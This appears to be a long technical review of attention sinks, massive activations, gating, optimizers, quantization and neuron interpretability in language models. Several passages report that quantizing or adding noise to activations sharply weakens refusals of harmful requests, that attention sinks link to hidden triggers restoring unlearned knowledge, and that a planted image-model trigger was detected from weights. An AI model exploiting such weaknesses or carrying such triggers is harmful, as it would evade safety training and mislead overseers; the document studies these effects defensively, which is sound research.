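| Current representation, one gate per head | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current representation, a single gate for each token | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (a learned constant per head) | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Position in the text | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| The token's starting vector | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Only gates that take the current representation as input and act on each head or coordinate separately nearly eliminated the sinks. A gate whose input identifies the current word but not its context lacks the information to determine whether a head is needed. The third and last gates in the table have the same sink ratio, but their largest activations differ by a factor of six, so the sink ratio does not determine how large the activations become.

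### What the gate does to gradients

A gate also acts during the backward pass of training. In the account of Chen, Lin and Yao, massive activations shield the earlier layers from the gradients that pile up at the first token. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, extended this account to gated attention. The gradient at the value vector of a sink token $s$ becomes

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\,\Gamma_t\,\delta_t$$

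where $\delta_t$ is the gradient arriving just after the gate for token $t$, and $\Gamma_t$ is a diagonal matrix with that token's gate values. Every term passes through the gate. If all gates stood at 0.116, the average that Qiu and colleagues measured, the first token would collect about 12% of the gradient it would otherwise get, even with the same attention weights.

Kim, Shin and Park trained models of the Pythia-410M design with and without the gate. The gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 8.4% to 1.3%, and the largest activation from 320 to 67. The gradient at the first token's value vector fell from 25 to 5.7 times the average of the other tokens. This comparison doesn't separate the gate's direct effect on gradients from the effect of having fewer sinks. To isolate the direct effect, they took a gated model with about a billion weights, kept its attention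 weights and incoming gradients fixed, and recomputed the first token's gradient as if the gate were absent. The actual gradient was far smaller than the recomputed one in all layers.

That shows that gates weaken the gradient, but not that the weaker gradient keeps the activations small. The experiment in which Chen, Lin and Yao changed only the gradients is better evidence for this second claim. It also helps explain the odd result that a gate on value vectors removed most of the massive activations but left much of the sink. Such a gate weakens the gradients that reach the first token but doesn't let the head turn off its output.

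Kim and colleagues also argued that the gate weakens the sink's contribution to the head outputs more than it weakens everything else, but the support for this is mixed. Measured by raw size, the gate shrank both about equally, keeping 4.7% of the energy in directions closely aligned with the sink and 4.4% in the others. A difference appeared only after they rescaled every coordinate to the same variance. The gate then kept 74% in the sink-aligned directions and 94.5% in the others.

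### Optimizers, weight decay and the training objective

The gating experiments changed only the architecture. Other researchers have changed the training method while keeping the architecture the same, and their results suggest that architecture is not the sole cause of extreme activations.

The usual optimizer, Adam, divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been, so every weight gets its own step size. This may explain why outliers sit on single coordinates. The additions that make up the residual stream work the same way in any set of axes, but Adam treats each axis separately and so can create a privileged basis, a set of axes that features tend to line up with. In 2023, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out LayerNorm and rounding errors as causes of this alignment and attributed it to Adam, as McClendon and colleagues recount.

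McClendon and colleagues then studied what limits the size of the outliers. AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, updates the weights $w$ that write to a coordinate by

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,(\tilde{g} + \lambda w)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\tilde{g}$ is the gradient after Adam's rescaling and $\lambda$ is the weight-decay coefficient. The weights grow as long as the gradient pushes them outwards more strongly than decay pulls them back. In Pythia-410m, the push from the raw gradient on the large coordinates was about 0.0001, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01, so without Adam's rescaling these weights would have shrunk. With the rescaling, the push exceeded the decay.

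In a model with 51 million weights, the team varied $\lambda$ and found that the peak activation $m$ was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so four times the weight decay halves the peak. That is what a balance of forces would give if the outward push weakened in proportion to $1/m$:

$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \sqrt{c/\lambda}$$

with $c$ a constant. The team worked out the $1/m$ from the measured peaks, so the formula summarizes the data and does not predict it independently. They also continued training from a point near the peak. Without weight decay, the typical activation kept rising, and with it, the typical activation fell by 11% at a constant learning rate. The largest activation was noisier and only levelled off. Decay therefore controls the size of activations during training, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it removes the sink.

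When Sun and colleagues doubled the training data of their standard model to 200 billion tokens, the sink ratio rose from 46% to 63%, while the largest activation halved to 1,848. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value reduced the sink ratio to 18.6% but also worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 11.8.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the best-known result on optimizers in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens and got almost none of the usual outliers. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for a standard model. After reduction to 4 bits, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. The method added only 2% training overhead.

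The recipe replaces Adam with Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of giving every weight its own step size. Park and colleagues also made two architectural changes at the same time. They replaced the separate gains in RMSNorm with a single one, so that normalization cannot amplify individual coordinates, and they added a learned projection that spreads out large values coming from the embedding table. The main comparison therefore shows that a billion-weight model can train on a realistic amount of data without outliers, but not how much of this is due to the optimizer.

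*TWEO* reduces extreme outliers from more than 10,000 to less than 20 by adding a term to the loss, without changing the architecture.

Sinks depend on the training objective too. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) trained softmax models with about a million weights to find a value hidden in a sequence of symbols. When the loss covered every position, the first token received 31.6% of the attention on average, though the three runs varied widely (45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%). When the loss covered only the final answer, the average was 4.9%, and the models found the value about equally often (33.3% of the time, against 32.0% with the full loss). This agrees with Ran-Milo's proof, in which the sink forms because a head must produce nothing at idle positions. If the loss ignores those positions, the head can produce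 anything there. Restricting the loss in this way is of little use for language models, because they learn by predicting every token.

Softmax attention thus creates a need for sinks if the objective requires an output at idle positions. The size of the activations then depends on normalization, the optimizer and weight decay. Head size also affects sinks. Sun and colleagues found a sink ratio of only 4.1% when each head had 8 dimensions instead of 128, though perplexity rose to 11.3. Developers can remove the outliers in several ways, and gating so far has the best evidence of also improving the model.

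### An outlier that came back

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested a different idea about where massive activations come from. The residual stream serves both as scratch space for intermediate results and as the place from which the model finally reads its answer. If massive activations are a fix for this double role, a model with a separate place for its answer should not develop them. Vemula therefore split the stream in two. Layers can write to and erase from a scratch stream $D$, while a protected stream $C$ only accumulates:

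$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell)$$

Here $c_\ell$ is a gate between 0 and 1, and $P$ is a learned map. By the end of training, the model computes its predictions from $C$ alone.

In models with 290 million weights, an outlier still appeared in the protected stream. It was smaller than in a standard transformer, with the largest coordinate at 7.0 times the median instead of 28.3 times. But it was more concentrated on the first token, where it was 3.36 times its average size over all tokens, compared with 1.01 times in the standard model. A penalty that pushed the model to write to $C$ less often raised this ratio to 4.69. Models with 160 million weights behaved similarly. Vemula concludes that the outlier's magnitude and structure are separate, and that the structure returns because the model needs it.

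The evidence supports the separation of magnitude and structure better than the claim about need. The map $P$ starts out as the identity, so $C$ begins as a sum of copies of $D$. The outlier in $C$ sat on the same coordinate as the one in $D$, and may have been carried over because nothing in training discouraged it. The standard model's concentration of 1.01 also means that its large coordinate was about equally large on all tokens, so it is an outlier feature rather than a massive activation in the usual sense. A fourth model in the same experiment, an ordinary transformer with QK-norm, had a similarly small outlier (6.8 times the median) with a concentration of only 0.13, at about the same perplexity, so a model at this scale can do without the first-token pattern. The split stream also kept ordinary softmax attention, so its heads still could not switch off. Vemula trained each configuration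 only once.

### Hybrid models and million-token contexts

Models that mix full attention with linear attention provide another test of whether softmax causes extreme activations, because only some of their layers use it. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that the large values in these models rise just before each full-attention layer and fall after it. In models with one full-attention layer in every twelve, the peak between two consecutive full-attention layers came directly before the second one in at least 99.4% of cases, for all five types of linear attention they tried.

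In one model, layer 11 wrote an extreme value into a single coordinate of a token's activation, layer 12 used the token as a sink, and an update of the opposite sign in layer 12 then cancelled most of the value. This is the same rise and fall as in an ordinary transformer, compressed into two layers. When full attention is more frequent, the values have fewer layers in which to fall. In a 1.3-billion-weight hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, the activations between two peaks averaged 18% of the lower peak when one layer in twelve used full attention, and 78% when one in three did.

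Su and colleagues also trained hybrids of 340 million weights from scratch with a single full-attention layer, placed early, in the middle or late. The spike moved with the layer, and since nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that full attention determines where massive activations appear, at least in models of this size.

Adding an output gate to the full-attention layer made the spike much smaller, but a weak peak remained throughout training. Removing the gates from the linear layers made the spike only moderately larger. The pattern also appears in all 12 public models the team examined, which have 1.2 billion to 397 billion weights and include Qwen3.5 models whose full-attention layers have gates. The remaining spike in those Qwen3.5 models may be small, since Chen, Tian and colleagues measured a peak of only 132 in one of them.

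A few coordinates can still matter a great deal. In six hybrids with Gated DeltaNet, Su and colleagues set the four largest coordinates of the first token to zero before every full-attention layer. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Accuracy on everyday physics questions fell only from 70.1% to 66.8%, but accuracy on the hardest test of finding a hidden fact in a long text fell from 36.9% to 4.3%. Zeroing four random coordinates instead, which they tried in two of the models, left performance close to normal. These results show that a finished model relies on its spikes, but not that a model needs to develop them. The gated models of Qiu and colleagues did better with hardly any.

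No one has published measurements of attention sinks in contexts of a million tokens. Moonshot AI advertises a window of that length for Kimi K3, which combines 69 linear-attention layers with 24 gated full-attention layers, but Rizwan and colleagues point out that the model's technical report gives benchmark scores and no data on sinks. Qiu and colleagues also report only benchmark scores at 128,000 tokens. Their measurements of attention to the first token used ordinary test text.

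Rizwan and colleagues' own models cannot provide the missing evidence, because they process at most 768 tokens. In these models, the gate halved the largest activation, from 75 to 36, but reduced the first token's share of attention only from 31.6% to 26.1%, well within the variation between runs. The reduction was probably small because the gates had not learned to close after 1,500 training steps. Their average value was 0.69, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model. Beam's gates, by contrast, start out almost closed.

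A fall in the first token's share of attention can also be misleading at longer context, because an even split would give every token less. In the ungated version of these small models, the first token's share fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768, but rose from 30 to 97 times what an even split would give it. Rizwan and colleagues plan to test Kimi K3 at seven lengths up to a million tokens. Under criteria set in advance, they will count the sink as fixed if the first token gets less than 5% of the attention at every length, and as not fixed if it gets more than 20% at any. They will average over only the 24 full-attention layers, because linear attention produces no weights that can be measured this way.

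## What extreme activations mean for safety

Developers can remove extreme activations without making a model less capable. Whether this also makes the model safer depends on how the extreme values affect low-precision copies of the model, tools for reading its activations, and its resistance to tampering.

### How one large value ruins the rounding

To quantize activations, one rounds them to a small set of evenly spaced values. In the simplest scheme, the largest entry of a vector $x$ sets the step $\Delta$ between those values:

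$$\Delta = \frac{\max_j |x_j|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad \hat{x}_j = \Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x_j}{\Delta}\right)$$

Here $b$ is the number of bits and $\hat{x}$ is the rounded vector. With 8 bits, the denominator is 127. If the largest entry is 4, the step is about 0.03, and rounding barely changes an entry of 1. A single entry of 1,000 raises the step to about 7.9. Every entry between −3.9 and 3.9 then rounds to zero, including those near 1. With 4 bits and the same largest entry of 1,000, the step is about 143.

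RMSNorm doesn't solve this because, apart from its gain, it shrinks all entries by the same factor. In the earlier example, it left one entry of 63.9 and thousands of about 0.06. The 8-bit step is then 0.5, so the small entries still round to zero.

A separate step for each token confines the damage from massive activations to the few tokens that have them, but it doesn't help with outlier features, which are large on many tokens. Another remedy is to rotate the activations before rounding and build the opposite rotation into the weights:

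$$WX = (WT)(T^{-1}X)$$

where $W$ is a weight matrix, $X$ holds the activations and $T$ is the rotation. The result is the same before rounding, but a suitable rotation spreads the entry of 1,000 over all 4,096 coordinates, at about 15.6 each. The largest entry is then around 20, and the 8-bit step falls to about 0.16.

Researchers have measured the effect of outliers on rounding and on general ability. Chen, Tian and colleagues found that 8-bit rounding errors tend to be larger in models with larger peak activations. By the formula above, the rounding step is about 1 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has a peak of 132, and about 5,500 for Gemma 3 27B, which has a peak of 696,320. Su, Zhang and colleagues describe an optimizer, OrthoAdam, that reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1. With OrthoAdam, 4-bit weight quantization raised perplexity by 0.3 rather than 3,565.

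These comparisons report ability but not refusals. When Qiu, Huang and colleagues reduced the weights and activations of their outlier-suppressing models to 4 bits, general performance fell by 1.50 points with gated attention and 1.23 points with gated normalization. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) compares several attention designs after quantization, using perplexity and school-level maths problems.

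### Whether quantization weakens refusals

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*. They kept the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at 16 bits, changed only the activations, and gave the model 520 harmful requests.

| Change to the activations | Harmful requests answered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
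| None | 0.19% | 8.05 |
| 8 bits (SmoothQuant) | 41.92% | 9.56 |
| 8 bits (OmniQuant) | 33.46% | 9.85 |
| 4 bits (SmoothQuant) | 55.19% | 10.35 |
| 4 bits (OmniQuant) | 47.11% | 10.79 |
| Smallest 10% set to zero | 5.00% | 8.05 |
| Smallest 25% set to zero | 28.85% | 8.09 |
| Smallest 50% set to zero | 57.12% | 8.57 |

The last three rows matter most here because a step that is too coarse also sets small values to zero. Setting the smallest quarter of the activations to zero barely changed how well the model predicted text, but the model then answered more than a quarter of the harmful requests.

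The team also added random noise to the activations of ten models, and in all of them compliance with harmful requests rose well before the text became meaningless. In Llama 2 7B Chat, compliance rose from 1.34% to 56.73%, while perplexity rose only from 7.84 to 7.91. Noise in the first few layers accounted for most of the effect.

The 8-bit results are surprisingly bad. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found only minor changes with an 8-bit floating-point format, which has finer steps for small values. SmoothQuant also scales outliers down before rounding, so the table doesn't show the effect of untreated outliers.

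Most other studies quantize only the weights. The worked example then doesn't apply directly, although two common methods, AWQ and GPTQ, use recorded activations to decide how to treat the weights. The results vary widely:

- Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models of up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them text quality held up while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B. In the GGUF format, versions with 5 or more bits changed refusals by less than 3 points.
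- Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, reduced Qwen3-4B to 4 bits. Its compliance with requests to deceive rose from 42.7% to 53.7%, and with unsafe requests from 14.7% to 19.0%. At 8 bits the figures were 47.0% and 13.3%. With only 300 prompts per test, differences of about four points could be chance.
- Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had five linguists rate answers from Llama 3.1 8B. They judged 90.6% safe at 16 bits, 90.8% with a 4-bit method called QUIK, and 78.8% with a 2-bit method. On Mistral 7B, however, QUIK was the least safe of the three 4-bit methods, according to a model acting as judge.
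- Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested three methods that combine quantization with fine-tuning. On harmless data, these raised the success rate of harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat from 0.3% to between 16.9% and 42.3% at 4 bits. At 8 bits the range was almost the same (15.1% to 41.7%), so the fine-tuning may be more to blame than the lost precision.

*Silent Alarm* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that quantization can strengthen refusals. Refusals often drop after weight quantization, but not always, and a drop provides little evidence about activation outliers.

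Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, came closer to testing the outliers themselves. They quantized both weights and activations to 4 bits, with and without rotations that spread outliers. Llama 3.1 8B's score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, fell from 62.6 to 37.5 with plain rounding, but only to 54.8 with a rotation method called QuaRot. Rotation doesn't change the model's output before rounding, so this looks like good evidence that outliers damage safety.

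That reading has two problems. First, plain rounding also raised perplexity from 7.23 to 118, so the model had lost most of its abilities, not just its safety training. Second, SafetyBench doesn't measure refusals. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose ability to refuse had been deliberately removed. It scored 73.9 on SafetyBench, the same as the original, although the linguists rated only 58.7% of its answers safe.

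Wee and colleagues also found that smaller errors don't guarantee better safety scores. They tuned the quantization to keep the model close to its safety-trained version and away from the version before that training. The resulting model had a safety score of 60.1, against 57.5 for the best conventional method, even though its perplexity was slightly worse (8.41 against 8.29).

None of these studies compares the safety of architectures with and without outliers. The teams that trained matched models, such as gated and ungated ones, tested their ability but not their safety, and the safety tests used finished models. A model with an outlier-free architecture would plausibly keep its refusals better at low precision, since outliers increase rounding errors and errors in the activations can weaken refusals. Testing this would require giving matched models the same safety training, quantizing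 their activations in the same way and comparing their refusals.

### How extreme values distort measurements

Researchers often use cosine similarity to judge how alike two activation vectors are. Suppose two tokens have 4,096 coordinates of size 1 with unrelated signs, so their similarity is about 0. Setting one shared coordinate to 100 in both raises it to

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 4{,}095} \approx 0.71$$

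even though the other 4,095 coordinates still have nothing in common.

Variance-based methods have a similar problem. Principal component analysis looks for the directions along which activations vary most, and a few huge values can supply most of the variation. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a bound for the case where the first token is unusually large. If $M$ is that token's squared length and $R$ is the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, the strongest direction accounts for a share $p_1$ of the total, with

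$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens align with the first. Take 1,000 tokens with 4,096 coordinates of size 1 and no alignment. Raising one coordinate of the first token to 1,000 gives a share of at least 20%, and raising it to 10,000 gives at least 96%. The analysis would then suggest that the model uses almost a single direction, whatever the other 999 tokens contain.

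Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first feed-forward layer adds to the first token. The massive activation and the attention sinks disappeared, and a measure of how evenly the representations use different directions stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to its usual 0.02.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found the same kind of collapse in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, where very few components explained 90% or even 95% of the variance. The largest activation was about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B, which did not collapse this way.

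That contrast probably arises because Li and Subramani recorded activations only at words in a sentence, while Llama's extreme values occur at the marker that starts the text. Delisle and Tan (2026) included the marker in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and found that a single component explained 97% of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B. When they excluded this first token, the share fell to 3%. In Qwen2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%, so excluding the first token does not solve the problem in every model.

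**Probes** are much less affected by extreme activations than cosine similarity is. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, from a model's activations. In Li and Subramani's experiments, probes for grammatical form kept an accuracy of about 0.9 or higher in English throughout the network, including the layers where the variance had collapsed. A trained probe can give little weight to an uninformative coordinate, whereas cosine similarity does not reweight coordinates. Delisle and Tan found that removing the dominant component changed average probe accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. Their probes classified sentiment, emotion and news topics, so neither study shows how outliers affect probes for deception or harmful intent.

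**Sparse autoencoders** are more vulnerable. These are networks that learn a dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation from a few of them, in the hope that each direction stands for something meaningful. Researchers commonly judge them by the share of variance left unexplained. If the dominant component holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

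$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside that component}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

When the dominant component accounts for 99% of the variance ($w_1 = 0.99$), an autoencoder's error on everything else is about 100 times the reported error. Delisle and Tan's autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but did not explain 33% of the variance outside the dominant component.

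The same component also makes rankings of which features matter most unreliable. An autoencoder can rebuild one strong direction from many different sets of features, and each training run learns a different set. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second run. These features partly cancel each other outside the dominant direction, so removing one disrupts the cancellation and makes the removed feature look important. An interpretability team could spend its time explaining features that exist only because of the random seed.

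Delisle and Tan fixed much of this by removing the dominant component before training the autoencoder and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top features that recurred in other runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. But substantial errors remained outside the dominant component, so extreme activations are not the only problem for sparse autoencoders.

An architectural change can help too, at least in vision models. In DINOv2, an image model, the dominant component accounted for 96.2% of the variance across image patches. Adding register tokens, which give the model a separate place for its extreme values, reduced this to about 4% and nearly closed the gap between reported and real error. The same benefit is plausible in gated language models, but Delisle and Tan did not run that comparison.

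Even without extreme activations, variance would be an unreliable guide to importance. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, 96% of the high-variance directions differed from those that canonical correlation analysis selected as important.

### Attention sinks and hidden triggers

*Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) links attention sinks to hidden triggers that restore knowledge a model was supposed to have unlearned.

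There appears to be no published test of gated models for the same weakness. The survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues covers this security problem and gating separately and cites no study connecting them. Gated models have few sinks to exploit, so they might resist attacks better, but they might also learn to respond to a trigger in some other way.

Defenders can also use sinks. *Surgery* (2026) compares how strongly each attention head uses its sink on harmful answers and on refusals. In one test, the number of heads with stronger sinks on harmful answers grew from 553 to 580 as the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data rose from zero to half. Disabling such heads made the model less harmful. A gated model would have little sink activity for a defence like this to use.

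## Activation functions and whether neurons can be read

Researchers train sparse autoencoders because a model's own neurons are often hard to interpret. Whether a single neuron means anything depends partly on the activation function. Without one, a feed-forward layer could use any set of axes between its two matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. For any rotation $R$,

$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 R^{-1})(R\,W_1)\,x$$

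so one could change every neuron's value and leave the layer's output the same. An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately breaks this symmetry. ReLU turns the vector $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If one first rotates the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves alone, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ again. The result now depends on the axes, so the layer has a privileged basis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, argue that this makes it plausible, but not certain, that features line up with neurons. The residual stream has no such axes by design, although Adam seems to create some.

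Many neurons are polysemantic. One neuron in an image model, for example, responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. In 1,024 dimensions, only 1,024 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) constructs more than a million directions whose cosine similarity never exceeds about 0.06. If ten other features are active at strength 1, they change the reading of a given feature by at most about 0.6, and usually by much less because positive and negative contributions partly cancel. Superposition therefore works well when few features are active at once. A shortage of neurons works against the activation function's tendency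 to align features with individual neurons during training.

SwiGLU adds a further difficulty. The value of its $k$-th neuron is

$$n_k = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_k \cdot x)\,(u_k \cdot x)$$

where $g_k$ and $u_k$ are rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. A GELU neuron depends on one direction and never falls below about $-0.17$, so one mainly has to explain when it is large. A SwiGLU neuron depends on two. If the projections are 3 and 2, its value is about 5.7, and if they are 3 and $-2$, it is about $-5.7$, which pushes the residual stream the opposite way. Projections of 6 and 0.95 also give 5.7. The value alone doesn't reveal which projection was responsible, and the two signs may need separate descriptions. Mack and colleagues met the sign problem in their own design, where positive and negative values of the same feature mostly stood for unrelated concepts. How much this matters for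 SwiGLU is unclear, because researchers seem not to have published a matched comparison of GELU and SwiGLU neurons.

### The SoLU experiment

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, designed an activation function to make neurons readable. GELU is approximately $z\,\sigma(1.7z)$. They replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over all the neurons in the layer and called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

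$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_k = x_k\,\frac{e^{x_k}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

With SoLU, large values suppress small ones, so the vector $(4, 1, 4, 1)$ becomes roughly $(1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02)$. SoLU also shrinks features more when they are spread over several neurons. The vectors $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ both have length 4, but SoLU turns them into about $(3.8, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. The feature with its own neuron keeps 95% of its length, while the one spread over four neurons keeps 25%.

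In early experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm right after the SoLU removed this penalty. The team then trained pairs of models, with and without this combination, at sizes from one to 64 layers (about 50 billion weights), keeping all other settings the same. Each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

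To measure readability, the team picked 60 random neurons from each model at five sizes. The raters were some of the paper's authors, and they didn't know which model each neuron came from. They saw about 20 text passages on which the neuron fired strongly and had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

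With 60 neurons per model, the difference at 64 layers is about five neurons, which chance could easily produce. The 25-point gap is nearly three standard errors at a single size and appeared at four sizes, so it is hard to dismiss as chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which raters would struggle to recognize in two minutes. They also trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, and it scored about halfway between the other two, so part of the improvement came from the normalization.

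SoLU models helped the team understand the first feed-forward layers, where they had made almost no progress in ordinary models. For example, they found three early neurons that respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively.

The extra LayerNorm also undermined the original idea. LayerNorm ignores the overall size of its input, so the denominator of the softmax cancels:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x \odot e^{x})$$

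If SoLU shrinks a vector because its features are spread out, LayerNorm enlarges it again. Spread-out features can therefore pass through as small values, which the raters could have missed because they looked only at strong activations before the LayerNorm. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal, since he knew which examples were which, but the result fits the theory. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU made some features easier to see and probably made others harder to see than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the readable neurons might wrongly believe they had understood the whole layer.

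The team also came to see the rating method as a poor guide for choosing architectures. In a note added after publication, they wrote that strong activations reveal little about what a neuron does when it is weakly active, especially once designers optimize for readable strong activations. The SoLU study remains the largest controlled test of whether an activation function can make neurons more readable, but it measured a narrower property than the team had hoped.

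### Layers that can be analysed from their weights

Removing the SiLU from SwiGLU leaves a bilinear layer:

$$\mathrm{Bilinear}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big((W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

Each output is a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates. For any output direction $u$, one can collect these weights in a symmetric matrix $Q$ and split it into eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

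$$u \cdot \mathrm{Bilinear}(x) = x^{\top} Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

This form describes the layer exactly for every possible input, and researchers can compute it without running any text through the model. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that a layer with a SiLU has no such form.

A product of two inputs shows how the eigenvectors work:

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

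The two squares cancel when only one input is active, but the first dominates when both are active and positive, so the pair acts like a logical "and". Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, found this pattern in a story-writing model with 33 million weights. One output feature responds to words like "not" and flips the expected sentiment of the next word. Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and $-0.66$. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their effects nearly cancel. Adding a negation makes the positive effect larger than the negative one.

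Pearce and colleagues chose that circuit because it was clear, but they also tested features more broadly in models of up to 335 million weights. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough to predict the activation with a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active. However, the method still depends on sparse autoencoders, which supplied the output directions. When they trained the autoencoder 16 times longer, the average correlation across its features rose from 0.17 to 0.59, but its reconstruction error barely changed.

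Bilinear layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU layers. In small models, SwiGLU reached the same loss with 6% less data, but the two were equal after the same training time. In *tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) found them about equal in models with roughly 500 million weights. When he also replaced softmax attention with a bilinear form, the model needed about 4% more data. He is uncertain about the true difference, which he puts anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better, partly because the code he started from favored softmax.

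According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, the practical obstacle to bilinear models is that they must be trained from scratch, because most deployed models use gated layers with a nonlinearity. Pearce and colleagues found a possible way around this by fine-tuning TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, while gradually removing the nonlinearity from its SwiGLU layers. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy fine-tuned normally. They measured only the loss, so this shows that conversion is feasible but not that the converted layers are readable.

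Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, used the exact form to detect a hidden change. They trained an image classifier to label any house-number image with a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing its outputs on clean images with those of the earlier version missed the change, because none of those images contained the diamond. Their method instead compares the functions the weights compute, and it detected the change and traced it to the digit 9. To use it, an auditor would need an earlier version of the model, and every part of the network, including attention, must have a suitable form. Their language test used a model with only two layers.

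### Sparse activity, sparse weights and experts

ReLU neurons output zero for negative inputs, so a complete account of how a layer processes one token can leave out the inactive ones. GELU neurons still output small values for negative inputs, which adds many small contributions to the account. ReLU neurons can still be polysemantic when they are active. Jha and Reagen (2024), in *ReLU's Revival*, trained small GPT-2 models on code and found that perplexity was 2.5% worse with ReLU than with GELU in models with LayerNorm, but about 8% better in models without it. All their models had fewer than a billion weights. They studied attention patterns rather than neurons, so the benefit for readability is still inferred from how ReLU works rather than measured.

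**Weight-sparse transformers** limit the connections between neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models at OpenAI on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Limiting a neuron to input from only a few coordinates discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them.

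The team tested the models on 20 simple coding tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

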